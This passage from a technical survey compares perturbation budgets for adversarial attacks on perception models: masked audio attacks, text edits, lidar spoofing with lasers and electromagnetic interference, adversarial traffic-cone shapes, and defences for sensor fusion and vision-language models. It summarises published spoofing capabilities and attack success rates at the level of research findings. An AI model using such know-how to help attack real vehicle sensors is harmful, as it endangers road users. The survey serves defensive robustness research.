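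Their alternative, R-LPIPS, uses adversarial training and gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same noise. Replacing an LPIPS limit of 0.5 with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5 lowered one defended model's accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2% under the stronger of two attacks. They present this as a weakness in the defence, but the new limit may simply allow larger changes because the two metrics use different scales.

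In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used human judgment instead of a formula. A person picked the altered images that looked most like the original, and a search program generated new candidates from those choices. The search found images that fooled the model after about ten rounds of questions. They also report that different people made similar choices, which suggests that individual taste is less of a problem for comparing images than one might fear.

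### Hiding a change behind other sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if their pitches are close, an effect called masking. Music compression uses it to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. Ettenhofer and colleagues used a masking model from an audio compression standard to calculate, for each frequency, how loud an added sound could be before people would hear it. Their attack penalises only the part of the perturbation above that threshold, whereas an ordinary attack penalises the perturbation's l2 norm.

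They also made a version of each attack that accounts for room echoes. The table shows how often listeners judged each kind of recording not clean, and gives d′, calculated using the 18% false-alarm rate for originals.

| Attack | Average signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Judged not clean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7 | 86% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, with echoes | 15.6 | 98% | 3.0 |
| Masked | 7.1 | 64% | 1.3 |
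| Masked, with echoes | 3.6 | 94% | 2.5 |

The masked attack adds about 37 times as much energy as the ordinary one, but listeners flagged it less often. Basing the budget on detection instead of signal-to-noise ratio would therefore reverse which attack counts as the larger change.

The listeners also heard pairs of recordings and tried to pick the original. They were right 80% of the time with both the ordinary and the masked attack, a d′ of about 1.2 for each. So the masked attack's clear advantage with single recordings disappeared when people heard two. With 50 answers per attack, chance could explain some of the difference between the two tests.

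Equipment may also affect detection. The listeners took the test on their own phones and computers, and about a third used speakers instead of headphones. A cheap speaker in a noisy room could hide a sound that is obvious through good headphones. A detection budget therefore has to include the equipment and the task along with the d′.

*Dompteur* (2021) defends against attacks by forcing attackers to make changes that people can hear. Listeners rated the quality of several versions of a recording against the original, and the results confirmed that the changes had become audible. This defence helps only if someone is listening and would act on what they hear. The short sound that mutes Whisper works whether or not anyone notices it, and Salamati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers do not always aim to stay close to the original.

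### Text and point clouds

Anyone who compares two sentences letter by letter can find a changed character, so a side-by-side test is not very informative for text. It is more useful to show readers one version and ask whether it reads naturally. Researchers usually ask separately whether the altered text means the same as the original.

Ratings of how natural a text sounds can also give a d′, as long as readers rate the original texts too. Suppose readers score reviews from 1 to 5, and give 3 or less to 60% of altered reviews and 30% of originals. Counting those low scores as detections gives a d′ of z(0.6) − z(0.3) = 0.78. Typing errors in the originals would raise the false-alarm rate, so the same misspelling would be easier to detect in a newspaper article than in a chat message.

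But detection is a poor guide to harm in text. In the sentence about a drug that is "now safe", readers would notice the misspelling "nwo" but have no reason to suspect "not". The reversal of meaning would therefore count as the smaller change under a detection budget.

People can look at a point cloud only after software has drawn it. If a car 4.5 metres long fills 450 pixels on a screen, moving one of its points by 10 centimetres shifts a dot by up to 10 pixels. If the screen shows 100 metres of street across 1,000 pixels, the same movement shifts the dot by one pixel at most. Dot size and viewing angle matter too, so the results of a viewing test depend partly on how the software draws the points.

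More fundamentally, nobody watches raw lidar data while a car is driving, so even a reliable d′ for moved points would describe an inspection that never takes place. That d′ could still be useful for attacks on stored scans that someone reviews later.

### Whether the correct answer has changed

Human judgement can still matter when an attack doesn't need to go unnoticed, because people often decide what the correct answer is. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the masked attack usually made the speech recogniser output a sentence the attacker had chosen. Listeners often noticed something wrong with the recording but transcribed the original words correctly every time, so the recogniser's output was a mistake even when the noise was audible.

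This suggests a second human scale, on which two changes are equal if they alter people's answers equally often. On this scale, the masked speech attack would be a very small change and the switch from "now" to "not" a very large one. A detection test would probably give the opposite order. An attack that must both go unnoticed and cause a genuine error needs a limit on each scale.

For lidar, the correct answer depends on what is in the street. If an attacker moves the points on a parked car by two metres, the car is still where it was. Human labels of the original scan can therefore show that the detector is wrong, but they don't limit how far the attacker may move the points.

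## Matching changes by what an attacker can physically do or afford

An attacker's equipment limits how far the points in a lidar scan can move. A physical budget sets such limits directly, as a sticker's area, a speaker's loudness, a number of false points or a sum of money. Two changes count as equal if an attacker needs the same resources to make them.

### Stickers, loudspeakers and words

Suppose an attacker has a square sticker 10 centimetres wide. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object of width w at distance d appears 1,000 × w/d pixels wide, so the sticker covers 100 pixels from 10 metres away and 1,600 from 2.5 metres. The attacker can print any colour inside the square but can't change anything outside it. A count budget similarly limits how many pixels can change, but the number the sticker covers grows as the camera approaches, and those pixels are always side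 by side.

The loudness of an attacker's loudspeaker can be converted into a relative budget by comparing its sound with the speech that reaches the microphone. In open air, sound drops by about 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If a person and a loudspeaker are equally loud, and the person stands 1 metre from the microphone and the loudspeaker 10 metres away, the attacker's sound arrives 20 decibels below the speech, which is a λ of 0.1. Moving the loudspeaker to 2 metres from the microphone at the same volume raises λ to 0.5.

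For text, the natural limit is which words the attacker writes. If a model summarises fifty 200-word reviews and the attacker posted one of them, the attacker controls every word of that review and none of the other 9,800. A count budget of 2% allows the same number of changes, but it would also let the attacker turn "now" into "not" in other people's reviews. Delattre and colleagues used a more realistic limit, letting an attacker add tokens only at the end of a text.

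### How many false points a lidar accepts

An attacker can fire laser pulses that a lidar registers as reflections of its own pulses, causing it to record points where there is nothing. Researchers have measured how many false points their equipment can add, mostly on the VLP-16, a spinning lidar with 16 lasers.

The first practical LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2017, added about 10 points to a scan. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) put the reliable maximum at 60, within a horizontal angle of 8°, and noted that better equipment could raise it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the limit to 200, and later work raised it to about 4,000. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues added more than 6,100 points across about 82° indoors, and up to 7,950 points outdoors. A full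 scan in their indoor tests would contain roughly 29,000 points, so the attacker controlled more than a fifth of it.

These tests took place within 10 metres of the sensor. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, starting from 110 metres away. The attacks could add at least 1,000 points at that speed. In earlier attacks on moving vehicles, the vehicles travelled at 5 kilometres an hour at most.

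Attackers can also use electromagnetic interference. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used it to add over 16,000 points to a VLP-16 scan, compared with the fewer than 3,000 they give for the best laser attack at the same rotation speed. A lidar that takes a fixed number of measurements per second records half as many points per turn when it spins twice as fast, which may be why their laser figure is lower than the one Sato and colleagues measured.

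The growth in the number of points an attacker can fake also changes what an attack tests. According to Sato and colleagues, a convincing scan of a nearby car takes about 2,000 points across 15°. An attacker with 60 or 200 points had to exploit a weakness in the detector to make it report a car. An attacker with 6,000 can fake a scan of the whole car, so a detector that reports a car has read the scan correctly. Beyond about 2,000 points, a successful attack therefore tests the sensor more than the model.

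Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) use such a limit as a budget in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*. In simulation, they tried to hide 100 cars from MVX-Net, a model that combines camera and lidar, by adding lidar points above each car without changing the image. They allowed one point per laser ray, only at the vertical angles where the lidar has lasers, and only within 10° horizontally. The attack hid 39% of the cars with 20 points and 99% with 200. The 10° limit was meant to reflect current equipment, but Sato and colleagues had already covered eight times that angle.

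### Whether the attacker controls the points

The number of false points can be a poor measure of an attack's strength, because random pulse timing in a lidar makes false points land at unpredictable distances. Sato and colleagues tested seven lidars and measured how much some of them vary this timing.

| Lidar | False points added | Typical distance error from random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 19,182 | 26.0 m |
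| VLP-32c | 9,711 | No random timing |
| VLP-16 | 6,523 | No random timing |
| Helios | 3,203 | 1.5 m |
| L515 | 321 | 7.5 m |
| XT32 | 113 | No random timing |
| OS1-32 | 28 | 33.3 m |

The attacker could add the most false points to the Horizon's scan, but could only scatter them. The VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the attacker could draw a chosen shape. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so its false points come in pairs at equal distances, and the XT32 checks for a pattern in its own pulses. The count for the OS1-32 was low mostly because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

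Even on the VLP-16, each false point missed its intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. The usual limits on displacement per point allow much finer control than this. The LiDAR-SHIELD tests, for example, let an attacker place every point exactly, up to 10 centimetres away in any direction. A laser attacker can move points only along the laser's line of sight, but can move them by many metres, far beyond that limit. In tests by Jin and colleagues, electromagnetic interference shifted distances by up to 10 centimetres, the same size as the LiDAR-SHIELD budget, but the attacker did not choose a separate direction for each point.

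*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) simulated attacks on software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar scans, with the attacker controlling between 10° and 80° of the view. It compared differently shaped walls of false points and found that shape, not just a larger area, was critical for causing lasting errors.

Models also differ widely in how often they are fooled under the same physical limit. Sato and colleagues tested five copies of PointPillars, each trained on a different data set. In attacks on the lidars with random timing, false cars fooled the copy trained on nuScenes every time, the KITTI copy 30% of the time and the Waymo copy 16% of the time. These results can be compared directly because every copy faced the same simulated equipment.

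Sensor makers can tighten the limit too. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip for pulses that come in pairs, with a random gap and a random ratio of strengths. The sensor accepts only reflections that match both. Under attack, 73% of measurements survived with the check and none without. The researchers applied the check to recorded data and tested only one kind of attack, indoors, so a working sensor on the road could perform quite differently. Still, a budget of "6,000 points" clearly applies only to one attacker facing one sensor, and a new version of either can make it obsolete.

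### One object in front of two sensors

So far each attack has had its own equipment and its own limit. A single physical object can alter several inputs at once, and then the laws of optics fix how the changes relate. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed such an attack, called MSF-ADV. It changes the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, so that a self-driving car's camera and lidar both miss it. The calculation follows a chain:

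1. Start with a digital model of the object, S, and move the corner points of its surface to get a new shape, S′. No coordinate of any corner may move by more than ε.
2. Calculate how the lidar's beams would hit the new shape, which gives an altered point cloud.
3. Calculate how the camera would see it from its own position on the car, which gives an altered image.
4. Run the detectors on both, and use their confidence that an object is there to improve the shape. Repeat.

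If R_L and R_C stand for the lidar and camera calculations, the two perturbations are

δ_L = R_L(S′) − R_L(S) and δ_C = R_C(S′) − R_C(S), with ‖S′ − S‖∞ ≤ ε

The only budget is ε, which limits the change in shape and is measured in centimetres. The changes to the image and the lidar data both follow from the altered shape S′, so there is no need to decide how many pixel levels equal a centimetre of lidar error.

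Cao and colleagues placed a one-metre-tall traffic cone 7 metres in front of the car in 100 street scenes from KITTI. An attack succeeded only if both the camera and the lidar detector missed the cone. The success rate was 100% with ε at 2 centimetres, 93% at 1 centimetre and 76% at half a centimetre. Random dents of about the same average size as the 2-centimetre attack succeeded 8% of the time, so the shape of the dents mattered far more than their size.

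The effect persisted when the objects were printed, at least in small tests. A lidar on a real car missed a printed 75-centimetre cube in 107 of 108 scans but detected an ordinary cube of the same size in 84 of 99. To test the two sensors together, the researchers used a model road and a cone at less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions but found the normal cone at 19.

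The exchange rate between pixels and centimetres in such an attack changes with distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels again, moving the edge of a cone sideways by 1 centimetre shifts it by 1.4 pixels from 7 metres away, but by only 0.3 pixels from 35 metres. If part of the surface moves 1 centimetre towards the car instead, the lidar distance changes by 1 centimetre at either range, and the outline in the image hardly moves. Even a single object therefore has a set of pixel and centimetre changes that can occur together, rather than one fixed rate between them.

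Separate budgets for lidar and images allow a very different set of changes from those a physical object can cause. A limit of 2 centimetres per lidar point and 8/255 per colour value would let an attacker move points on a building while changing pixels in the sky, which no traffic cone can do. The cone can also exceed the image limit. Where its edge moves by a few pixels, grey road replaces orange plastic, and the colour values may change by 100 levels or more. Robustness within the separate budgets therefore doesn't guarantee safety from the cone, and a successful attack within them may be one that no object could produce.

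Shape changes, measured in centimetres, could also be used to compare sensors. A researcher could find the smallest ε at which the camera detector misses the cone and, separately, the smallest at which the lidar detector does. The success rates above can't provide these values because they require both detectors to fail. The comparison would apply only to changes of shape. Cao and colleagues left the cone's colours alone, partly because odd colours would attract attention. Paint alters the image but barely affects the lidar, so if an attacker may also repaint the cone, the budget needs a separate limit on colour changes.

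The same method works for several sensors of one kind. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) places one digital object beside a vehicle and calculates how it looks in every camera around a self-driving car, including where other things partly hide it. With a separate limit for each camera, the front and side views could show two incompatible objects.

### Blur in pixels and radar errors in per cent

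Zhou, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) used changes with physical causes but measured them on scales that have nothing in common. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five models that combine camera images with radar, which locates objects by radio waves and returns far fewer points than lidar. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. The attacks changed the data from one sensor at a time in recorded scenes from nuScenes.

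The eight camera attacks blurred or distorted the image. For most kinds of blur, the strength was the width of the kernel (the window of pixels that the software blends together), which ranged from 15 to 80. For a lens held in front of the camera, the strength was a focal-length setting of 5, 10 or 15. The strengths of the three radar attacks were percentages: the error in measured distance, the share of points removed, and the number of false points relative to the original total.

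The table shows how much four of these attacks, each at its strongest setting, changed the results of four models. The first two results are falls in mean average precision, a detection score, and the other two are rises in average distance error.

| Model | Gaussian blur, kernel 75 | Radar distance error of 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
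| RADIANT, detection | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN, detection | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance | +417% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN, distance | +96% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

These are relative changes because most of the models scored differently in the camera and radar tests even without an attack. CRN, for example, started at 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that camera attacks do much more harm than radar attacks, and this clearly holds for the settings they tested. But they say they do not directly compare strengths between kinds of camera attack, since a kernel of 15 and a focal length of 15 share only the number. Comparing camera attacks with radar attacks requires even more caution, because nothing in the scales makes a kernel of 75 equal to a distance error of 200%.

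The strongest blurs are also severe. In a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is about 63 pixels tall. A vertical motion blur of 80 pixels would smear each point on the car over a distance greater than the car's height in the image.

The radar attacks were probably far from the worst possible. Adding 10% false points slightly raised both detection scores, from 0.575 to 0.582 for CRN. An attacker who chose the positions of the false points to mislead the model might do much more damage with the same number of points.

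The test with missing points is easier to interpret. Losing 70% of the radar points lowered each detection model's score by about 3%, which suggests that these models make little use of radar. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the models mostly rely on the camera to propose objects and discard radar points that do not fit. Like removing a whole modality, this test needs no exchange rate.

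The study could have used the attacker's means to set comparable limits for each sensor. Sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser can cause motion blur, so the limit on blur could be the sound's loudness at a given distance. The limit on false radar points could be the transmitter's power. The study would then compare what one attacker could do to each sensor from the same roadside.

### Money as the common unit

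Loudness and transmitter power are still different units, but both have a price. Limits on spending suit tabular data, such as rows of facts about loan applicants or social-media accounts. In a cost-bounded attack, every change to a feature j has a cost cⱼ, and the attacker may make any set of changes for which

Σ cⱼ ≤ B

where B is the most the attacker will spend.

Suppose a model detects fake social-media accounts, and a fraudster can gain 1,000 followers for $10 or get an account that is a year older for $30. A norm on the raw numbers would treat the first change as a thousand times larger, though it costs a third as much. A norm also gives a change and its reverse the same size, but their costs can differ, since gaining followers costs money and losing them is free. The weighted norms that Erdemir and colleagues used could include prices as weights, but they would still give both directions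 the same size.

Measuring the budget in money also gives a reason for choosing a particular B, because a fraudster who expects to make $100 from an account has no reason to spend $150 disguising it. There is no comparable argument for setting the limit at 8/255 for an image.

A price list could in principle also cover stickers, loudspeakers and lasers. An attacker who uses stickers against the camera and a laser against the lidar pays for both, and so must split the budget B between them. Cao and colleagues give this added cost as one reason to prefer a single object that attacks both sensors. Another is that the attacker would have to synchronise two separate attacks.

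The cost of changing an input depends on how the attacker does it. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, points out that a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in the right place can all produce the same false lidar points. A perturbation therefore costs as much as the cheapest way to make it, and a new method can lower that cost even if the model stays the same.

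Attack equipment also improves. The number of false points that researchers could add to a VLP-16 scan grew about 600-fold in six years. A conversion between budgets based on 2019 equipment would have made lidar look much safer than it was by 2023.

The number of attacks also matters, because one purchase can serve many of them. For example, an attack on a lidar might need $10,000 of equipment plus $10 each time, while an attack on a camera might need a new $200 printed sign each time.

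| Number of attacks | Cost per lidar attack | Cost per camera attack | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,010 | $200 | Camera |
| 50 | $210 | $200 | Camera |
| 100 | $110 | $200 | Lidar |
| 1,000 | $20 | $200 | Lidar |

The lidar becomes the cheaper target from the 53rd attack onwards. Which sensor is weaker therefore depends on how many attacks are made, so the answer would differ between an occasional vandal and an organised group, even with the same prices and the same model.

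Attacks on real sensors can cost more to develop than to repeat. Jin and colleagues expect an attacker to need expensive equipment to find a lidar's weakness, but cheaper equipment to exploit it. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, consider an attacker who has put malicious software inside the sensor. The attacker pays once for software that could affect a whole fleet. In their tests on a real vehicle, such software hid an obstacle and caused a collision, even though the vehicle's cameras were working normally.

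An attacker with software inside the sensor also escapes most of the physical limits. The software edits the scan directly, so it can add or delete points without a laser's aiming error or narrow angle. Similarly, someone who uploads an image file instead of putting a sticker on a road sign can change every pixel separately at almost no cost per pixel, so neither prices nor the sticker's area limits them. A model that reads road signs in a car and also sorts photographs on a website therefore needs a different budget for each use.

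## How budgets decide which defence looks robust

A developer picks one budget to train a defence, and a tester picks another to attack it. Either choice can change which defence looks most robust, even within a single modality.

### Training budgets and test budgets

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against l-infinity noise, with budgets from 1 to 32 levels out of 255. They tested the classifiers on that noise, on l2 noise and on six other kinds of change, including warping and artificial fog and snow. For each kind, they added up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for reference models trained against that kind. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the references.

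| Training budget, in levels | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Score, l-infinity noise | Score, l2 noise | Average score, six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

A tester who used only l-infinity noise would prefer 32 levels to 4, but one who used l2 noise or the six other kinds would prefer 4. Where the budget applies can matter as much as its size. For example, the product penalty beat VARMAT when attacks changed features but lost to it when they changed inputs.

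The test budget also affects which defence looks more robust. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs starts behind. The model trained at 32 levels cannot overtake the one trained at 1 level until an attack lowers the latter's accuracy by more than 15 points. A small test budget can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Kang and colleagues trained one model against l2 noise, and it seemed to withstand weak warping but failed against strong warping. A very large budget brings every model's accuracy close to zero, so all defences look equally weak.

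With two modalities, there are two training budgets and two test budgets to choose.

### Training on the camera or the lidar

Wang and colleagues built four detectors from YOLOv4, a standard image detector. One used only the camera, one used only lidar converted into a depth map, and two combined both sensors, through either early or late fusion. On 202 scenes from Waymo, their mean average precision without an attack was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for the camera and 0.238 for lidar.

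They then trained the models against attacks on one sensor, with a budget of 2 levels per colour value for images and 0.3 metres for lidar. The table shows how early fusion scored on unaltered scenes after this training.

| Attacks used in training | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Whole image | 0.200 | 0.411 |
| Whole lidar scan | 0.301 | 0.398 |
| Lidar points on cars only | 0.338 | 0.412 |

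On Waymo, training on image attacks lowered the model's score by 45%, and training on lidar attacks lowered it by 17%. On KITTI, training with the same two budgets lowered the score by 14% and 17%. Image training therefore looks much more harmful than lidar training on Waymo but slightly less harmful on KITTI. The KITTI models started from weights learned on Waymo, while the Waymo models started from scratch, which may explain part of the difference. The KITTI test also used only 118 scenes.

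On Waymo, image training even made early fusion less robust to image attacks, except at very large budgets, where every model did badly. This is less surprising given that a model that scores 0.200 without an attack cannot outperform the undefended model until that model also falls below 0.200. Wang and colleagues blame a kind of overfitting that makes the model too cautious. After training on whole-image attacks, the late-fusion model drew far too large a box around a car.

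Training on images also greatly reduced robustness to lidar attacks, while training on lidar usually reduced robustness to image attacks, but by less.

Some of these findings would hold under a different pair of budgets. The fusion models beat the single-sensor models under the same attack, measured in the same unit, so that comparison doesn't require converting between image and lidar budgets. Neither does the finding that image training reduces lidar robustness, because lidar robustness is measured in metres both before and after training. That reduction still depends on the image budget, since training with a budget close to zero would change almost nothing.

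The claim that image training harms the other sensor more than lidar training does is much less certain. It compares an image budget of 2 levels with a lidar budget of 0.3 metres, with no basis for treating the two as equal. Training with budgets of half a level and 1 metre might well reverse the result.

Wang and colleagues themselves halved AVOD's lidar training budget to 0.15 metres because its lidar input was especially weak. AVOD uses a top-down view of the scan, which preserves each point's movement, while the depth maps in the other models partly smooth it out.

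Adversarial training on both sensors together, with budgets of 2 levels for the image and 0.3 metres for the lidar points, made early fusion slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole scan. But it made all the fusion models less robust than their undefended versions when the attacker moved only the lidar points on cars. The tests attacked one sensor at a time, so they do not show how robust the jointly trained models are to an attack on both.

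### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues, the team that studied single-source attacks on models with three inputs, proposed a defence that looks for the input that disagrees with the others. It works in three steps:

1. A separate network turns each input into features.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and estimates the probability that each input is the altered one, or that none is.
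3. The model computes four combinations of the features, three that each leave out one input and one that uses all of them. It averages the four, weighted by those probabilities.

If the odd-one-out network assigns a 90% probability to an attack on the sound, the combination without sound gets 90% of the weight. Training updates only the odd-one-out network and the layers that combine features, so accuracy without an attack changes little.

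The three test tasks were recognising actions in cooking videos (EPIC-Kitchens), detecting objects (KITTI), and judging whether speakers in video reviews of films are positive or negative (MOSI). The attacker had full knowledge of the defence. The table gives accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens and MOSI and average precision for cars in KITTI, all in per cent. The last column gives results for an undefended model trained without the attacked input.

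| Task | Attacked input | Budget | No defence | Odd-one-out defence | Input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Video frames | 8/256 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Motion | 8/256 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Sound | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI | Camera | 16/256 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI | Lidar depth | 16/256 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| KITTI | Stereo depth | 16/256 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
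| MOSI | Video | 8/256 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| MOSI | Sound | 0.8 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI | Text | One word per sentence | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Without an attack, the undefended models scored 30.2% on EPIC-Kitchens, 93.5% on KITTI and 79.8% on MOSI.

On EPIC-Kitchens, the scores without the defence don't show which input is weakest, because the budgets were large enough to bring all three to zero. The audio limit of 0.8 is about 26 times the frame limit, but the two are on unrelated scales. If the spectrogram holds natural logarithms of energy, a limit of 0.8 lets the attacker multiply or divide the energy in each cell by up to about 2.2.

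On KITTI, the lidar depth map looks weakest for cars, and the stereo depth map, which software estimates from two cameras, looks weakest for pedestrians and cyclists. The camera image and both depth maps had the same perturbation limit of 16/256. For the camera image, that is 16 levels of brightness. If a depth map runs from 0 to 1 over 80 metres, the same limit is 5 metres, far more than the 0.3 metres that Wang and colleagues used in training. The depth maps may therefore look weak mostly because of the budget.

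Text looks least robust on MOSI, where it is also the most informative input. A model that uses only text scores 75.2%, compared with 69.1% for video alone and 59.3% for sound alone. The study did not test a larger change to the video, which might do more harm than changing one word per sentence.

The defended scores depend less on the budgets. In all three tasks, the input with the lowest defended score is also the one whose removal hurts performance most. This makes sense because discarding a suspicious input has nearly the same effect as removing it. But the defence works only if the network detects the change. On EPIC-Kitchens, it detected 73% of altered frames, 89% of altered motion inputs and 85% of altered sound inputs. An attack with a smaller budget might do less direct damage but go undetected more often.

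Two older defences show how a ranking can depend on which attack matters most. On EPIC-Kitchens, a method that gives each input an adjustable weight scored 6.2% under attacks on frames, 14.3% on motion and 7.0% on sound. A method that trains on altered inputs and then mixes the features scored 6.6%, 12.0% and 8.0%. The first is better against attacks on motion, and the second against the other two.

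The attacker's knowledge also matters, because a weak test can make two very different defences look almost the same. When the attacker prepared changes against a model with only one input, the odd-one-out defence led the adjustable-weight method by less than 2 points on each input, instead of 8 to 15.

### A defence that scores better under attack

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training of the whole model on MOSI.

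| Defence | No attack | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 61.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Odd-one-out | 82.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

They conclude that their method gains about 20 points without an attack and loses a little under attack. But the adversarially trained model scored higher on attacked clips than on unaltered ones, so its true robust accuracy is at most 61.2% for every input. With that limit, the table gives no evidence of a loss under attack, although a better attack could also lower the odd-one-out scores.

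The two studies disagree about when to combine inputs. Wang and colleagues found that, before adversarial training, early fusion was more robust than late fusion, especially to whole-image attacks. Yang and colleagues found late fusion more robust. When an attacker changed one of five frames from a video, their early-fusion model recognised 22.5% of the actions and their late-fusion model 67.0%. Poorly matched budgets between input types cannot explain the disagreement, because each study attacked the same input in both kinds of model. The studies used different tasks and networks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion lets a corrupted input interfere while the model is still extracting features from the clean ones.

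### Allowing one changed word

Image-only defences look strong until the attacker can also edit text. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) presents MAT, a defence for models that match pictures with captions. MAT trains on attacks that first replace a word in the caption and then alter the picture to move it further from that caption.

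They compared MAT with two defences that train only on altered images. FARE keeps the embedding of an altered image close to that of the original, while TeCoA-ITR trains the model to match altered images with their captions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 Flickr30k photographs for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first. The budgets were 2/255 for images and one token for text.

| Training | No attack | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
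|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| FARE, images only | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA-ITR, images only | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 27.5 |
| MAT, images and text | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 37.5 |

Under image attacks, TeCoA-ITR and MAT are effectively tied, differing by three photographs. Allowing one changed word puts MAT 10 points ahead. Under text attacks alone, ordinary training does best and both image-only defences do worse than no defence, which a test with only image attacks would not show.

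MAT can therefore be more accurate than ordinary training under a joint attack but slightly less accurate under text attacks. If the models are compared by the share of their original score that they keep, MAT also wins under text attacks, with 86% against 82%. The choice between accuracy and share kept can reverse a ranking even when the budget stays the same.

A single-source test can be misleading, as another version of MAT shows. This version altered each picture to move it away from its own original embedding instead of away from the caption. It scored 80.4% under text attacks, compared with MAT's 72.2%, but only 16.2% under joint attacks, compared with MAT's 37.5%.

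In image captioning, where the attacker has no input text to change, FARE beat plain MAT by 77.8 to 74.4 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Waseda and colleagues raised MAT's score to 83.6 by training with several human captions per image. The extra captions make the comparison with FARE uneven, but the gain shows that training data can matter as much as the choice of attacks.

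### What newer tests have found

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder to resist spelling changes and tested all four combinations of ordinary and robust encoders. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack, with a budget of 2/255 for photographs and one character for news articles.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Photographs | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0 | 44.7 |
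| Robust | Ordinary | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| Robust | Robust | 46.0 | 63.2 |

Making one encoder robust barely helped with the other modality. When the image encoder was already robust, using the robust text encoder lowered the score on photographs by 1.6 points and raised it on articles by 18.7. The robust text encoder stayed ahead on articles at every budget from one to five characters, so that ranking does not depend on which of these budgets is used. However, the researchers trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that change pictures and text together, for which Waseda and colleagues found the largest differences.

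Papers still use different budgets. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) allows one changed word and an image budget of 8/255, four times the image budget that Waseda and colleagues used with one token. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), which presents a defence for models that handle images and text, uses 1/255 and 4/255 for both training and testing.

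When the image budget is large, changing a word as well can add little further damage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with an ordinary CLIP image encoder scored 121.3 for captions without an attack, 12.9 at 4/255 and 6.3 at 8/255. At such budgets, a test that attacks both image and text mostly measures image robustness, so it may favour a defence that MAT would beat at 2/255.

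### Setting budgets by their effect

One way to stop either modality from dominating a test is calibration by effect. A researcher picks a reference model and a loss of accuracy, D, such as ten points. For each modality m, the researcher then finds the budget εₘ at which an attack on that modality alone costs the reference model exactly that much:

Aₘ(εₘ) = A₀ − D

Here A₀ is the reference model's accuracy without an attack, and Aₘ(εₘ) is its accuracy when the attacker changes only modality m.

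Kang and colleagues used a similar method to compare different kinds of change to images. For each kind, they measured the best accuracy adversarial training could achieve at a range of strengths. They chose the six strengths at which these accuracies were closest to those for l-infinity noise. Fog at a given position on its scale was therefore about as hard to defend against as noise at the same position.

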